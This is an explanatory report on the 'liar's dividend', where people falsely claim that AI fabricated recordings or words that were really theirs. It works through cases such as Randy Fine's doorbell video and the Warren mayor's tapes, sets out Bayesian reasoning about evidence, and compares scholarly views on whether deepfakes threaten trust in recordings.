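# Falsely Blaming AI for One's Own Words and Actions

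## What a false AI claim is and why it can be believed

A false AI claim is a statement that AI made or altered something the speaker, or the speaker's side, really said, wrote or did. The excuse can be believed because most people now know that software can imitate a real person's face, voice or prose well enough to fool an audience. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that it seems to record something that did not happen. Because deepfakes exist, a person filmed doing something embarrassing can suggest that the footage is one.

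### The Randy Fine video

Randy Fine, a Republican congressman from Florida, was knocking on doors before his party's August 2026 primary when a doorbell camera filmed a man in Fine campaign clothing on a voter's porch. The video, timestamped 4:55 p.m. on Sunday, August 16, shows the man ringing the bell, waiting, then opening the mailbox and leafing through the envelopes. It does not show him taking any. On August 18, the day of the primary, TMZ's *Rep. Randy Fine Caught Looking Through Homeowner's Mailbox While Campaigning* (2026) reported that Fine's office had confirmed he was the man in the video.

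Thirteen days later Fine gave a different account. TMZ's *Rep. Randy Fine Refuses to Admit To Video* (2026) reports that he told a reporter he did not know whether the footage was authentic, and that dozens of fake videos of him had gone around in the last two weeks of the race. According to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Rep Cornered on Creepy Mailbox Video* (2026), when the reporter brought up the confirmation, Fine answered, "No, my office said it looked like me." He then raised the possibility that AI had generated the footage. When the reporter objected that it did not look AI-generated, Fine backed off, saying, "I'm not saying it is, I'm saying I don't remember doing that." He said he had knocked on 500 doors.

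There is a good deal of evidence that this recording is authentic, meaning that it shows something that happened and was not altered in a way that changes what it shows. Police told TMZ that the homeowner was out, watched the man through her camera and called them (*Rep. Randy Fine Won't Face Charges Over Mailbox Video, Police Say*, 2026). In *What We Know About Ring Video Showing Man Looking Through Mailbox*, Payne (2026) compared the footage with a campaign video that Fine posted on August 18 and found the same outfit, minus the sunglasses. Fine's primary opponent had already spread the doorbell clip on August 17, so a forger could not have copied the clothes from that campaign video, though Fine may have worn them on other days.

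The police report names Fine only because the homeowner named him after "doing some digging". A city spokesperson told Payne that no authority had confirmed the identification.

### What counts as a false AI claim

Fine's remarks concerned a recording, but people can also falsely blame AI for their written words and decisions. What they deny differs in each case. With a recording, the speaker denies that the event took place. With written words, everyone may agree that the message exists but disagree about who wrote it, as when someone sends an abusive email and later says that a chatbot composed it. With a decision, the act and its consequences are plain, but the person attributes the choice to a machine. For example, a manager who personally chose which employees to dismiss may say that the software chose them.

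The definition requires the statement to be false, but the speaker need not be lying. A politician who has visited 500 porches may forget one of them and sincerely suspect that a video of the visit is fake. The statement that AI made the video would still be false if the visit happened.

Some similar statements fall outside the definition. A person who correctly reports a deepfake is telling the truth, and real deepfakes do occur. In April 2026, deputies in Seminole County, Florida, investigated a video that seemed to show a crime near one of their patrol vehicles. Surveillance footage showed that the incident had never happened, and the deputies arrested a man they accused of making the video with AI (*Fla. Man Arrested for Using AI Video to Fake Crime Involving Deputy*, 2026). A bystander who mistakes a genuine clip for AI is wrong, but isn't disowning their own words or actions. A lawyer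 who says that a chatbot invented the citations in a brief may be offering a poor excuse, but the statement is true if the chatbot did invent them.

In a plain denial, a person says "I did not do it" without alleging that anyone fabricated the evidence. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), an experimental study of how politicians answer scandals, distinguishes this from an allegation of fakery because the allegation, unlike a plain denial, gives the audience a reason to discount the evidence.

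People often disagree about whether a given claim is false, so this report applies the same standard to every party and country. A claim that AI made something counts as *shown false* when strong evidence from outside the speaker's side, or an admission from within it, establishes that the words or acts were real, and no comparably strong evidence contradicts this. An authenticated original file or a court's finding would be sufficient. The claim counts as *shown true* when equally strong evidence establishes the fabrication. All other claims are *disputed*, even when the evidence leans heavily one way.

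Fine's case should be classed as disputed. The evidence strongly favours an authentic recording, but Fine contests the only admission on record, the police got the identification from the homeowner, and Fine stopped short of saying that AI made the video.

### Two cases from 2017

People used this excuse before the AI tools it now refers to existed. Jim Fouts, the mayor of Warren, Michigan, faced a series of leaked audio tapes starting at the end of 2016. In the first, a voice mocks disabled people. More tapes followed in January 2017 with racist and sexist remarks, and Fouts denied that the voice was his, as CBS News reported at the time in *Jim Fouts, mayor of Warren, Michigan, denies making racist, sexist comments*. Schiff and colleagues quote him calling the recordings "phony, engineered tapes". That March he told a television reporter that someone could have made the tape with Adobe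 software, according to Hutchinson's *Warren Mayor Jim Fouts still denies it's his voice* (2017).

The evidence is better for the first tape than for the tapes about women and minorities. The person who recorded the first tape handed over the complete original, including metadata (information about the file) that survived only there. Ed Primeau, a forensic audio analyst, spent hours on the recording and its metadata and concluded that nobody had altered or synthesised it, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Fouts tape is not phony experts say*. His analysis showed that Fouts's claim about that tape was false. The source of the other tapes had supplied no originals, so Primeau could only compare voices.

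He did the same with another tape in 2019, in which the speaker talks of shooting a former chief of staff. His software put the likelihood that the speaker was Fouts at 99.3 percent, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Warren Mayor Fouts responds after recording alleges he threatened to shoot* (2019). But a voice comparison measures how closely two voices match, and a good enough imitation would match too. By then Fouts had admitted that he was the speaker on a similar tape, which a former appointee had given to the state police, but he kept calling the anonymous tapes manufactured. Those tapes remain disputed, with the evidence leaning against him. Fouts won a fourth term that November with 57 percent of the vote, still insisting that the tapes were fakes, as Michigan Public's *Fouts wins fourth term as Warren mayor* (2019) reported. The result does not show whether voters believed him or did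 not mind what was on the tapes.

The other case comes from Spain, where police used force on October 1, 2017 to stop an independence referendum in Catalonia that the government in Madrid considered illegal. Catalan News' *Police violence in Catalonia is 'fake news', says Spanish minister* (2017) gives the Catalan government's count of 1,066 people who sought medical care. Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, told Sky News that day, "I have seen fake photos that date back to 2012." According to HuffPost UK's *Spanish Foreign Minister Alfonso Dastis Points To 'Fake Photos'* (2017), the channel's reporter, who had been watching the police himself, replied that it was hard to fake things that happen in front of you. Three weeks later Dastis told the BBC that "many of those pictures have been proven to be fake pictures", then said under questioning that he did not mean all of them.

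He was right about some of the pictures. *#ElectionWatch* (2017), a check by DFRLab, a group that investigates online disinformation, traced one widely shared video of police "attacking Catalan voters" to a general strike in 2012. In another case, someone had pasted a giant Catalan flag into a real photograph. Fakes also circulated against the demonstrators, including a picture from 2008 that supposedly showed them beating a policeman. But many of the most dramatic images were authentic. A Spanish website had accused the politician Pablo Iglesias of manipulating reality with four pictures of the police operation, and DFRLab found that all four appeared to be genuine.

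It concluded that Dastis's claim "was not false", though the claim cast doubt on real evidence of police violence. Schiff and colleagues list him beside Fouts among politicians who dismissed credible reporting as fake. That seems too harsh, since Dastis said something true about some pictures in a way that invited people to doubt the rest. Such a statement is also harder to answer than a flat falsehood, because a fact-checker has to begin by agreeing with it.

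### Why the excuse can work

Neither man needed AI, and the vocabulary for what they were doing came a little later. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in a paper on deepfakes posted in 2018 and published in 2019. It means the benefit a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake, which is possible because people know that convincing fakes exist. Schiff and colleagues say the possible benefits include greater authority, better prospects of re-election and a better reputation. A person can make the false claim and gain no dividend.

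Why should it earn anything? Part of the answer is arithmetic. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, can be put in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a politician takes bribes, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A clip then surfaces that appears to show a bribe. If the politician is guilty, the chance of such a clip surfacing is 50 percent. If the politician is innocent, somebody would have to forge it, and the chance of that is only 0.5 percent as long as forgery is difficult. The likelihood ratio is 50 divided by 0.5, or 100. Multiplying the viewer's original odds by 100 gives odds of 25,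 so the viewer is now about 96 percent sure that the politician takes bribes.

If forgery becomes so easy that a clip like this would surface against an innocent politician 10 percent of the time, the ratio drops to 5, the odds come to 1.25, and the viewer's belief rises only to 56 percent, even though the clip and the politician's guilt haven't changed. The table adds a second viewer, a supporter whose belief starts at 5 percent.

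| Likelihood ratio of the clip | Belief of a viewer who starts at 20% | Belief of a viewer who starts at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 96% | 84% |
| 20 | 83% | 51% |
| 5 | 56% | 21% |
| 1 | 20% | 5% |

The supporter goes from fairly sure that the bribe happened to fairly sure that it didn't. Both viewers are reasoning correctly from what they believe about forgery, and the guilty politician can benefit even if neither is gullible or partisan. An innocent politician framed with a deepfake benefits in the same way, so viewers should not ignore the possibility of forgery.

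The viewer's own estimate of the ratio is what matters here, and an accused person can try to lower it. Fine's remark that there had been "videos of me doing all kinds of things" could do this, because the more fakes there are, the less any one video proves. Dastis's old photographs worked the same way. A viewer who had already allowed for fakes has no reason to change their estimate after such a remark, unless they learn something new from it about how common fakes are. A viewer who had not thought about forgery may lower their estimate a lot, and may lower it too far by treating footage that a homeowner watched live from her own camera as if it were an anonymous clip.

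The denial is a separate piece of evidence with its own likelihood ratio. If 90 percent of guilty people deny an accusation and 90 percent of innocent people do too, that ratio is 1, so the viewer at 96 percent should stay there. Even if 99 percent of innocent people deny it and 80 percent of guilty people do, the viewer's belief falls only from 96 to 95 percent, or from 56 to 50 if the clip was weak evidence to begin with. Saying "that's AI" takes almost no effort, so the guilty can say it about as readily as the innocent.

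An act that the guilty would avoid is much more informative. Mike Duggan, then mayor of Detroit, made this argument about Fouts in January 2017, in remarks carried by CBS News. If someone had forged the tapes, Duggan said, then someone had committed felonies, and Fouts should go to the state police that day and tell them, "I'll give you voice matches so that you can prove it's a fake." Suppose 60 percent of innocent people would do this and only 5 percent of guilty people would. If a viewer initially puts the probability of guilt at 56 percent, that estimate should fall to about 9 percent if the accused goes to the police and rise to about 75 percent if the accused stays at home. Duggan went further and said that failing to go would mean Fouts was lying, which is too strong because innocent people also have reasons to avoid the police.

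Further evidence can also make up for a weak clip. Three pieces of evidence with a ratio of 5 each multiply to 125, which raises the viewer's confidence from 20 percent to 97 percent, slightly higher than the single strong clip did. This holds only if the pieces are independent, so that one forger could not have produced them all. Three copies of one video count as one piece. Independence is why the homeowner's call to the police matters in the Fine case, and why a reporter standing in a Barcelona street was harder to dismiss than a photograph on Twitter.

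The arithmetic applies only to people who are trying to work out what happened. Schiff and colleagues call this route to the liar's dividend "informational uncertainty". They also describe a second route, "oppositional rallying", in which someone accused of wrongdoing blames enemies and gives supporters a reason to unite behind the accused. Fouts did this too when he said that his opponents were releasing phony tapes to "hijack" the city's Martin Luther King Day ceremony. Supporters may respond to such an appeal without changing how likely they think it is that a recording is real.

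## The view that the excuse is a serious and growing threat

In 2017 Jim Fouts, the mayor of Warren, Michigan, claimed that tapes of him were forged, which would have taken someone considerable effort at the time. Forgery has since become much easier. Some lawyers, philosophers and human rights workers conclude that the excuse will work more often as fakes improve, and that it will do harm well beyond the scandals in which people use it.

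### Chesney and Citron's argument

Most of the harms Chesney and Citron (2019) describe in *Deep Fakes* come from people believing in events that never happened. They list the liar's dividend last and call it "different in kind", since the liar is denying something that did happen.

The method that most impressed Chesney and Citron was the generative adversarial network, in which one neural network imitates a set of real examples and a second rates the imitations. The first adjusts to those ratings over many rounds. Chesney and Citron expected such tools to reach everybody, because making a deepfake requires knowledge but no scarce material. Governments can restrict access to plutonium, but they can't do much about a method that researchers have published. A New York Times reporter had already used a desktop program to put his face on the actor Chris Pratt's body. It took 1,861 pictures of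 himself and 1,023 of Pratt, and the result was only semi-realistic.

Events have confirmed this premise. The 1,861 pictures are no longer needed. Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions* explains that models such as Veo 3 and Sora 2 can produce a whole video scene from a written description or an image. Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five things 2025 taught us about AI deception and detection*, mention fake clips of police pulling over Queen Elizabeth and of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, shoplifting. They add that detection still lags.

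On this view, people learn from the news, official warnings and deepfakes themselves that a convincing video may be false, but they don't learn which videos are false. A guilty person can therefore appeal to that possibility as easily as an innocent one. As Chesney and Citron put it, the public's scepticism works "just as well against authentic as against adulterated content".

If awareness of deepfakes makes the denial credible, then the dividend "flows, perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public". A teacher who warns a class about deepfakes also prepares the pupils to doubt real clips, which makes a guilty politician's denial easier for them to believe.

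"In proportion" goes too far, because lessons on how to trace a clip to its source would help viewers see through the excuse. But a bare warning that any video may be fake could well have the effect Chesney and Citron describe, and bare warnings are the easiest to give. Sam Gregory, the executive director of the human rights organisation WITNESS, recalled in an interview with the Carnegie Council (2024) that WITNESS began telling people "Prepare, Don't Panic" in 2018, partly because others were using the panic about deepfakes to undermine journalists' accounts.

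The remaining premise is that people tend to accept information that pleases them, and deepfakes give them "a convenient excuse" for rejecting the rest. Chesney and Citron fear that this helps authoritarian leaders, since once truth becomes a matter of opinion, the most prominent people get to decide it. This is the weakest part of the argument, because they give no example of a leader who gained power this way. Later research supports the narrower claim that people can benefit from falsely calling something fake. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports evidence from several studies that doing so can raise a politician's public support.

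### How recordings keep speakers honest

Chesney and Citron worry about liars who escape blame for particular acts, but in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), Regina Rini, a philosopher at York University, thinks that everybody's honesty is at stake. She notes that people depend on each other's word for much of what they know. This is reasonable because listeners expect a speaker to be sincere and to know the subject, and someone who keeps failing at either gets a reputation as "a liar or an idiot". Recordings strengthen this arrangement by providing a check on what people say, which Rini calls an "epistemic backstop".

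Sometimes a recording corrects a particular statement, as when a White House tape revealed that President Nixon had ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's Watergate inquiry. Rini also cites Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, who in 2018 denied sexually harassing a reporter, but she had recorded him on her phone. Fukuda conceded that the voice perhaps sounded like his but said he couldn't tell, because he could "only hear my voice through my own body". The public did not believe him, and he soon had to resign.

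Rini thinks recordings more often influence what people say without anyone playing them. A politician who knows that every room is full of phones has a reason to describe a meeting accurately, even if he has no other reason to be honest. After Donald Trump fired the FBI director James Comey in May 2017, he hinted that there might be tapes of their conversations, then admitted a month later that he had none. The possibility of tapes still led many observers to trust Comey more. Comey knew about Nixon's tapes, so he presumably told his story expecting that a recording could surface.

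Deepfakes threaten the check that recordings place on speakers. They do so through what Rini calls backstop crises, public disputes in which a recording seems to settle a matter until someone plausibly calls it fake. Nixon could not have got away with calling his tapes fake in 1974. But Rini, no fan of Trump, imagined a tape surfacing late in the 2020 campaign on which he seemed to collude with Russian intelligence, and admitted she would have serious doubts about it. Whoever wins such a dispute, everyone who follows it learns that people can reasonably challenge even a damning tape. After a few more disputes, speakers stop worrying about what a recording might reveal, and the damage spreads from scandals to ordinary statements about public events.

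Rini's best explanation for why Photoshop didn't already cause this problem is that people have been able to check photographs against video. When a picture from late 2019 seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger at a rally, a journalist went looking for the video. There is no comparable way to check video.

The speed of forgery also matters. In 2016 Trump's campaign dismissed an accusation that its manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed a reporter's arm, saying that not one camera or reporter among more than 100 present had captured it. Reporters then found two videos of it from different angles. These were convincing because nobody could have faked two matching videos so quickly. If a forger can do that, a second angle is much weaker evidence, and the accused can dismiss both videos. Rini adds that video grips people more than still images do, and that forgers can mass-produce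 fakes until people give up trying to judge what is real.

Rini offers less evidence for her claim that recordings keep people honest even when nobody plays them. She suspects that people give false accounts less often than they did before recording became widespread, but she gives no figures and calls her own claims about backstop crises "speculative and somewhat vague". She has a stronger answer to those who think that everyone trusted video too much anyway. Even if they did, nobody alive in a rich country has practice doing without it. Losing video as reliable evidence would also do the most harm to people whose word others already discount, such as Black Americans who have used phone videos to prove police brutality.

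### How fakes weaken genuine videos

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming anything about why people tell the truth. He argues that deepfakes reduce how much information videos carry. His favourite comparison, set out clearly in *Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022), is with the venomous coral snake and the harmless king snakes with similar colouring.

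Suppose a wood contains 100 snakes, of which ten are coral snakes, and no other snake has their coloured bands. A snake picked at random has a 10 percent chance of being venomous, while a banded one is certain to be. Fallis borrows a measure from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, on which a signal carries more information the more it raises the probability of the thing it indicates:

information in bits = log₂ (probability given the signal ÷ probability without it)

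The bands carry log₂ (100 ÷ 10), or about 3.3 bits, of information. If ten of the harmless snakes also had bands, a banded snake would be venomous only half the time, and the bands would carry 2.3 bits. If all 90 had them, the bands would carry no information, although the coral snakes would look the same.

Deepfakes weaken genuine videos in the same way, as the falling likelihood ratio in the earlier bribery example showed. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) quotes Fallis as predicting that once deepfakes are cheap and easy to make, videos and photographs will be "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing". He makes a more modest claim about the present, writing that videos "now carry less information about the events that they depict". *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares and Artiga, 2022) quotes this passage, then argues that the loss may be negligible.

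Fallis also points out that someone can watch a genuine video, correctly believe that the event happened, and still not know that it did, because believing videos may no longer be a reliable way to form true beliefs. A liar who says "you can't know that this is real" could then be correct on that point.

Harris argues that the threat may not require any actual fakes. He imagines a party that is about to make a deepfake of an opponent using a slur, but cancels the plan when a genuine video of the slur turns up. No fake exists, yet viewers came very close to falling for one. The mere ability to make fakes can't be the whole explanation either. Film-makers have long had that ability, and a forger could just as easily fake a politician uttering a platitude, which hardly anyone worries about. Harris thinks the threat depends on how likely it is that convincing fakes of the relevant kind exist.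 If he is right, the excuse is strongest against scandalous footage of prominent people, which is the footage that matters most, and has almost no force against a home video of a friend.

### Cheap to allege, slow to disprove

A person can gain by falsely claiming that a recording is fake, even if they would eventually be proved wrong. Tech Policy Press' *What it now takes to establish a fact* describes dismissing something true as "nearly free", whereas checking is slow and getting slower because forgers can now fabricate the websites, documents and phone voices that fact-checkers used to rely on. According to Dashti's *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a forensic examination may require original files, devices, platform records, metadata, a record of who handled the file, specialist software, laboratory work and expert testimony.

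Even after all that work, the examiner may have no clear answer. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, warns that failing to find signs of editing does not prove that something is real, according to AI Directory's *UC Berkeley Hany Farid warns AI making media harder to trust*. An allegation of fakery is as easy to make as a plain denial, but unlike a plain denial, it gives the other side a specific claim to disprove, which they may be unable to do.

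They may also be short of time. In *Deepfake Expert Hany Farid Struggles to Verify Reality*, Saslow and Schaff describe a 2026 request for Farid to verify a viral video that appeared to show an American missile hitting an Iranian school, before the public made up its mind. A candidate who faces a true recording three days before an election only has to keep voters uncertain until they vote. Dashti, who writes about the International Criminal Court, argues that an objection that evidence is fake can delay a trial, force a costly dispute between experts or reduce the weight of the evidence, even if judges never accept it. But Dashti also warns that if courts ignored such objections until somebody proved the forgery, a poor defendant confronted with an actual deepfake might have no way to challenge it.

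As Gregory puts it, "you just need to cast doubt". WITNESS's *It's getting harder but not impossible to film, verify and preserve* (2026) reports the remark in connection with Alex Pretti, whom federal agents shot dead in Minneapolis early in 2026. Someone used AI to make an image from the real footage clearer and more dramatic, and the altered image was then used to discredit the authentic evidence. WITNESS names no official who used it this way, so the episode shows how doubt begins but does not establish that anyone falsely blamed AI.

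Although Gregory is a leading advocate of this view, he also took encouragement from Minneapolis, where bystanders' videos contradicted official statements and forced a political response. He called this "clearly an affirmation that we can still show what's real with video".

### What the view predicts

If the view is right, false AI claims should become more common. Some commentators think this is already happening. Poynter's *The real threat of AI is the collapse of trust* says politicians and even police have learned that they can dismiss photos and videos as fake. Nicole Shackleton, a law lecturer quoted in RMIT University's *The Repost #07* (2025), makes a similar point about people caught on camera committing crimes, harassing someone or being racist. A rising count would not be enough to confirm the view, because part of any increase may be a change of wording. Fouts, for example,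 would probably say "AI" today where he once said "phony, engineered tapes". Stronger evidence would be people claiming fakery when they would once have confessed or kept quiet.

The excuse should also work better against video over time, and if Fallis is right, it should gradually become as effective against video as it is against text. Anyone could always invent a written quotation, so deepfakes do little to make printed reports less credible, but they can make video much less credible. If Chesney and Citron are right, the excuse should work best on people who have heard the most warnings about deepfakes.

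If this view is right, people should also become less willing to believe authentic recordings, even when nobody has denied anything. Liars would gain nothing if people only got better at rejecting fakes. WITNESS runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which helps journalists and human rights defenders check contested media. According to Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* (2025), the cases Gregory presented at a summit in July 2025 included real content that appeared fake.

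Rini expects a slower change, in which people come to take less care to tell the truth about public events. In 2020 she was thinking perhaps five or ten years ahead, so the change should be starting about now. It would be hard to measure, because nobody knows how many lies the fear of being recorded used to prevent.

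## The view that the danger is limited or not new

Other researchers expect much less to change. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, and Sacha Altay, a psychologist at the University of Zurich, reviewed the elections of 2023 and 2024. They concluded that generative AI had influenced those elections less than people thought. They call the liar's dividend a real risk, but think that AI gives the liar "only a marginal advantage, if at all" over older methods. Politicians have always used whatever excuse was available, and its success depends mostly on whether the audience already trusts them.

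### What a false claim can cost

Blaming AI is also a gamble. Suppose that it gains a politician G points of support, compared with confessing or keeping quiet, as long as nobody exposes the lie. If somebody does, the politician ends up L points worse off than after a confession or silence. With a probability p of exposure, the lie pays on average only if

(1 − p) × G > p × L

or, rearranged, if p is less than G ÷ (G + L). With an invented gain of 10 points and an invented loss of 20, lying stops paying once the chance of exposure passes one in three.

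Witnesses and other recordings raise p. In August 2024 Donald Trump said that AI had generated a crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters. This falls outside the definition of a false AI claim because he wasn't disowning anything of his own, but it shows how corroboration works. Thousands of people had seen the crowd, and journalists had their own photographs (Atlantic Council, 2024). Doubters pointed out that Harris's plane showed no reflection of the crowd, but the plane was angled away from it.

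The loss L is mainly a loss of reputation. *How online misinformation works* (2025) describes how gossip increases this loss. People tell each other who is reliable, so a lie to one listener can damage the speaker's standing with many. But listeners punish lies and honest mistakes differently, so a careful speaker can limit the loss by wording a denial so that it could later pass as an honest mistake. Randy Fine's "I don't remember doing that" would be much easier to live down than a flat statement that the doorbell video was fake. Reporters can increase the loss by getting the accused to commit to details early, before anyone knows what other evidence exists. Trump's 2016 campaign had done this over Corey Lewandowski before the two videos turned up.

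A false claim also damages credibility that the speaker may need later. If voters learn that a politician has falsely blamed AI, they have less reason to believe that politician about a video that really is fake. This loss of credibility should matter more as deepfakes become more common, though it won't worry a candidate who is running for the last time.

The argument's weak point is the size of L. Simon and Altay themselves cite research in which fact-checks reliably corrected false beliefs but hardly changed how people felt about a candidate or meant to vote. *Cry fake news and gain support* reports that Schiff and colleagues found in one experiment that a fact-check can eliminate the politician's gain. But if exposure only cancels the gain, L is zero, and a politician with any chance of getting away with the lie still gains from it on average. For deterrence to work, exposed liars have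 to end up worse off than if they had confessed or kept quiet. Jim Fouts won another term after a forensic analyst had contradicted him about the first Warren tape.

### Older excuses and older fakes

In September 2024 CNN reported that Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, had made offensive comments on a pornography forum. Robinson blamed AI, but an expert told a local television station that this would be "nearly impossible", according to *‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024). By November he was suing CNN and blaming hacking, according to *GOP candidate’s message board mystery* (Robertson, 2024). Both excuses attribute the posts to another author without denying that they exist. A Washington Post headline cited by Tuquero had already called the AI claim "the 2024 version of the I-was-hacked defense". Trump's habit of dismissing unwelcome reports as "fake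 news" also predates AI, as AM 920 The Answer's *The president blamed AI and embraced doing so* points out.

AI may add little to the excuses available for written words, since a politician can already blame a hacker for a post. It adds more for recordings, because a hacked account doesn't explain a video that shows the politician's face.

*Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) supports the sceptics by showing that people often faked photographs long before computers. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who passed off multiple exposures as pictures of spirits, the New York World asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later Eugène Appert sold montages of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that had just fallen, labelled with dates and the names of the people shown. In 1898 the editor of a photography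 magazine wrote, "Everybody 'fakes'." Film-makers used toy boats to stage naval battles from that year's Spanish-American War.

Photographs nevertheless became trusted evidence, and Habgood-Coote, a philosopher at the University of Leeds, thinks a change in people's behaviour explains this better than any change in the camera. In the 1880s reporters commonly invented details to add colour to a story. By the late 1890s they saw themselves as professionals who reproduced facts, and "fake" had turned from a neutral word for a technique into an insult. Newspaper photographers then used the insult against colleagues who doctored pictures. Some papers kept printing composites into the 1930s, but by then doctoring a news picture broke a rule that most photographers accepted.

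Habgood-Coote concludes from this that viewers of a video rely on a practice of filming, editing and publishing, and on the rules that keep most people in it honest. In the same way, a person who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, built and maintained it, even without knowing who they are. He disagrees with Regina Rini's argument that video used to let viewers see an event for themselves and that deepfakes reduce this to taking somebody's word, because viewers were always relying on other people. In his view, deepfakes make the practice less reliable, as misleading edits already did, but don't change the kind of knowledge it offers. He also doubts that honesty needs one supreme check, since several imperfect sources can check each other.

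Keith Raymond Harris, whose *Real Fakes* set out the snake comparison, reaches a similar view in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*. He argues that a trusted source can vouch for footage whose appearance proves nothing. *Don't Panic (Yet)* gives the example of a poor-quality smartphone video shared by the BBC, which will have far more impact than a sharp video shared by an ordinary user. Viewers trust the BBC to have checked the video, and a forger can't gain that reputation through better software.

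Fallis argues that a viewer's belief about a genuine video can be true without being knowledge, and Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* makes the same point. The argument works well for anonymous clips but is less convincing for footage from a broadcaster that would have caught a fake.

In practice, embarrassing footage seldom starts with a trusted broadcaster. It usually comes from doorbell cameras, strangers' phones or political enemies, and a newsroom has to authenticate it before vouching for it. Harris also concedes that people can distrust sources that deserve trust. Some viewers of the 1969 Moon landing decided the footage was fake, although widely trusted broadcasters had carried it live.

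Habgood-Coote gives a good answer to predictions that nobody will believe anything, but a weaker one to the concern that a politician could falsely blame AI for a real recording. The politician needs only some voters to doubt that recording, and a modest loss of reliability may be enough.

### What cheap forgery changes

The best reply to the historical argument is that older forgeries took more work. Appert had to photograph the streets, pose actors, replace their heads with those of Communards and retouch the result by hand. Tuquero reports that in January 2024 a New Orleans street magician cloned Joe Biden's voice for a robocall in 20 minutes for one dollar. Habgood-Coote's remark that most deepfakes were "superbly janky" was fair in 2022 but is now out of date.

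Doctored newspaper pictures were clearly not rare before AI. But a convincing film of a named politician saying something he never said, which is the kind of forgery that matters for the excuse of blaming AI, was very hard to make. SecureWorld's *Can We Secure Politics Against the Evolving Threat of Deepfakes?* cites a British government projection of eight million deepfakes circulating online in 2025, up from about 500,000 in 2023, though most of them may have nothing to do with politics.

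Some sceptics accept that forgery has become cheaper but think this matters little. *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* describes generative AI as giving bad actors "a cost reduction, not new capabilities". That may be right about the spread of falsehoods, where a crude lie is often enough. It is a poor argument against worrying about the liar's dividend, because a large part of the reason to believe recordings was that they were expensive to forge.

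*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, contains a model of this effect. Let π be the share of circulating political recordings that are synthetic, s the share of synthetic recordings that a detector (software that looks for signs of AI) catches, and f the share of genuine ones that it wrongly flags. If no recordings carry signed proof of origin, the probability that a recording which passes the detector is genuine is

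(1 − π)(1 − f) ÷ [(1 − π)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)]

If a detector catches 70 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine recordings, a recording it doesn't flag is 97 percent likely to be genuine when one recording in ten is synthetic, and 88 percent likely when three in ten are. The chance that an unflagged recording is fake, which is the doubt a liar can exploit, therefore grows from 3 to 12 percent.

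A sceptic could fairly answer that 88 percent is still high, but the formula should use the share of fakes among recordings like the one in dispute. If half of all scandalous clips of candidates in the last week of a campaign were synthetic, the formula would give 76 percent, and a viewer without a detector would be left at 50 percent.

The comparison with early newspapers has another limit. Reporters and photographers took decades to make faking disreputable, and they could do it because newspapers had reputations to lose, which anonymous accounts don't. Elections will also take place whether or not new customs have formed by then.

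### Alarm as a source of the excuse

Sceptics also think that people who warn about the danger are partly responsible for it. Nick Clegg of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated during the 2024 elections. Yet *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites an American study in which four in five people expressed some worry about AI's role in election misinformation. These figures measure different things, but a politician who blames AI is appealing to that worry, however many fakes there are.

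If warnings exaggerate how common deepfakes are, they lead people to doubt genuine recordings more than they should. Simon and Altay fear that voters may doubt an election result merely because they believe AI could have corrupted it. Harris warns that talk of an apocalypse could become "a self-fulfilling prophecy of paranoia". The photograph of Kamala Harris's crowd fits this account, since people called it fake after months of official and expert warnings, though nobody can tell from one episode whether the warnings caused this.

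Chesney and Citron made the same point, so both sides accept that education about deepfakes can help liars. They disagree about whether the warnings are exaggerated. Ending the warnings would not solve the problem, because people now come across convincing fakes on their own, and people who haven't been warned are easier to fool. Simon and Altay concede that overreacting to AI may do less harm in the long run than underreacting.

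The argument that alarm about deepfakes gives liars a useful excuse is also hard to reconcile with the claim that AI barely helps them, because a useful excuse must work at least some of the time.

### Predictions

If the sceptics are right, blaming AI should work about as well as a plain denial from the same person to the same audience. It should work best on people who already support the speaker, and better video generators should make little difference. People may falsely blame AI more often, but mostly instead of saying "I was hacked" or "fake news", so the total number of false denials should stay roughly level.

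The excuse should also fail more often when there are witnesses, second recordings or an original file. Footage from established news organisations should keep most of its credibility. *Don't Panic (Yet)* suggests that people who are unsure what is real may rely more on sources they consider authoritative.

### Where the two views part

The most basic disagreement is over whether a false AI claim wins support at all. Schiff and colleagues found that it did when a scandal was reported in writing, but found no clear gain when the scandal was shown on video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that blaming a deepfake worked better than apologizing, even when people had watched the real footage. According to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes*, Schiff and colleagues suspect that the excuse may work better against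 video as awareness of deepfakes grows. The choice of comparison also matters, because an advantage over apologizing shows that lying can help, but only a comparison with a plain denial shows what mentioning AI adds.

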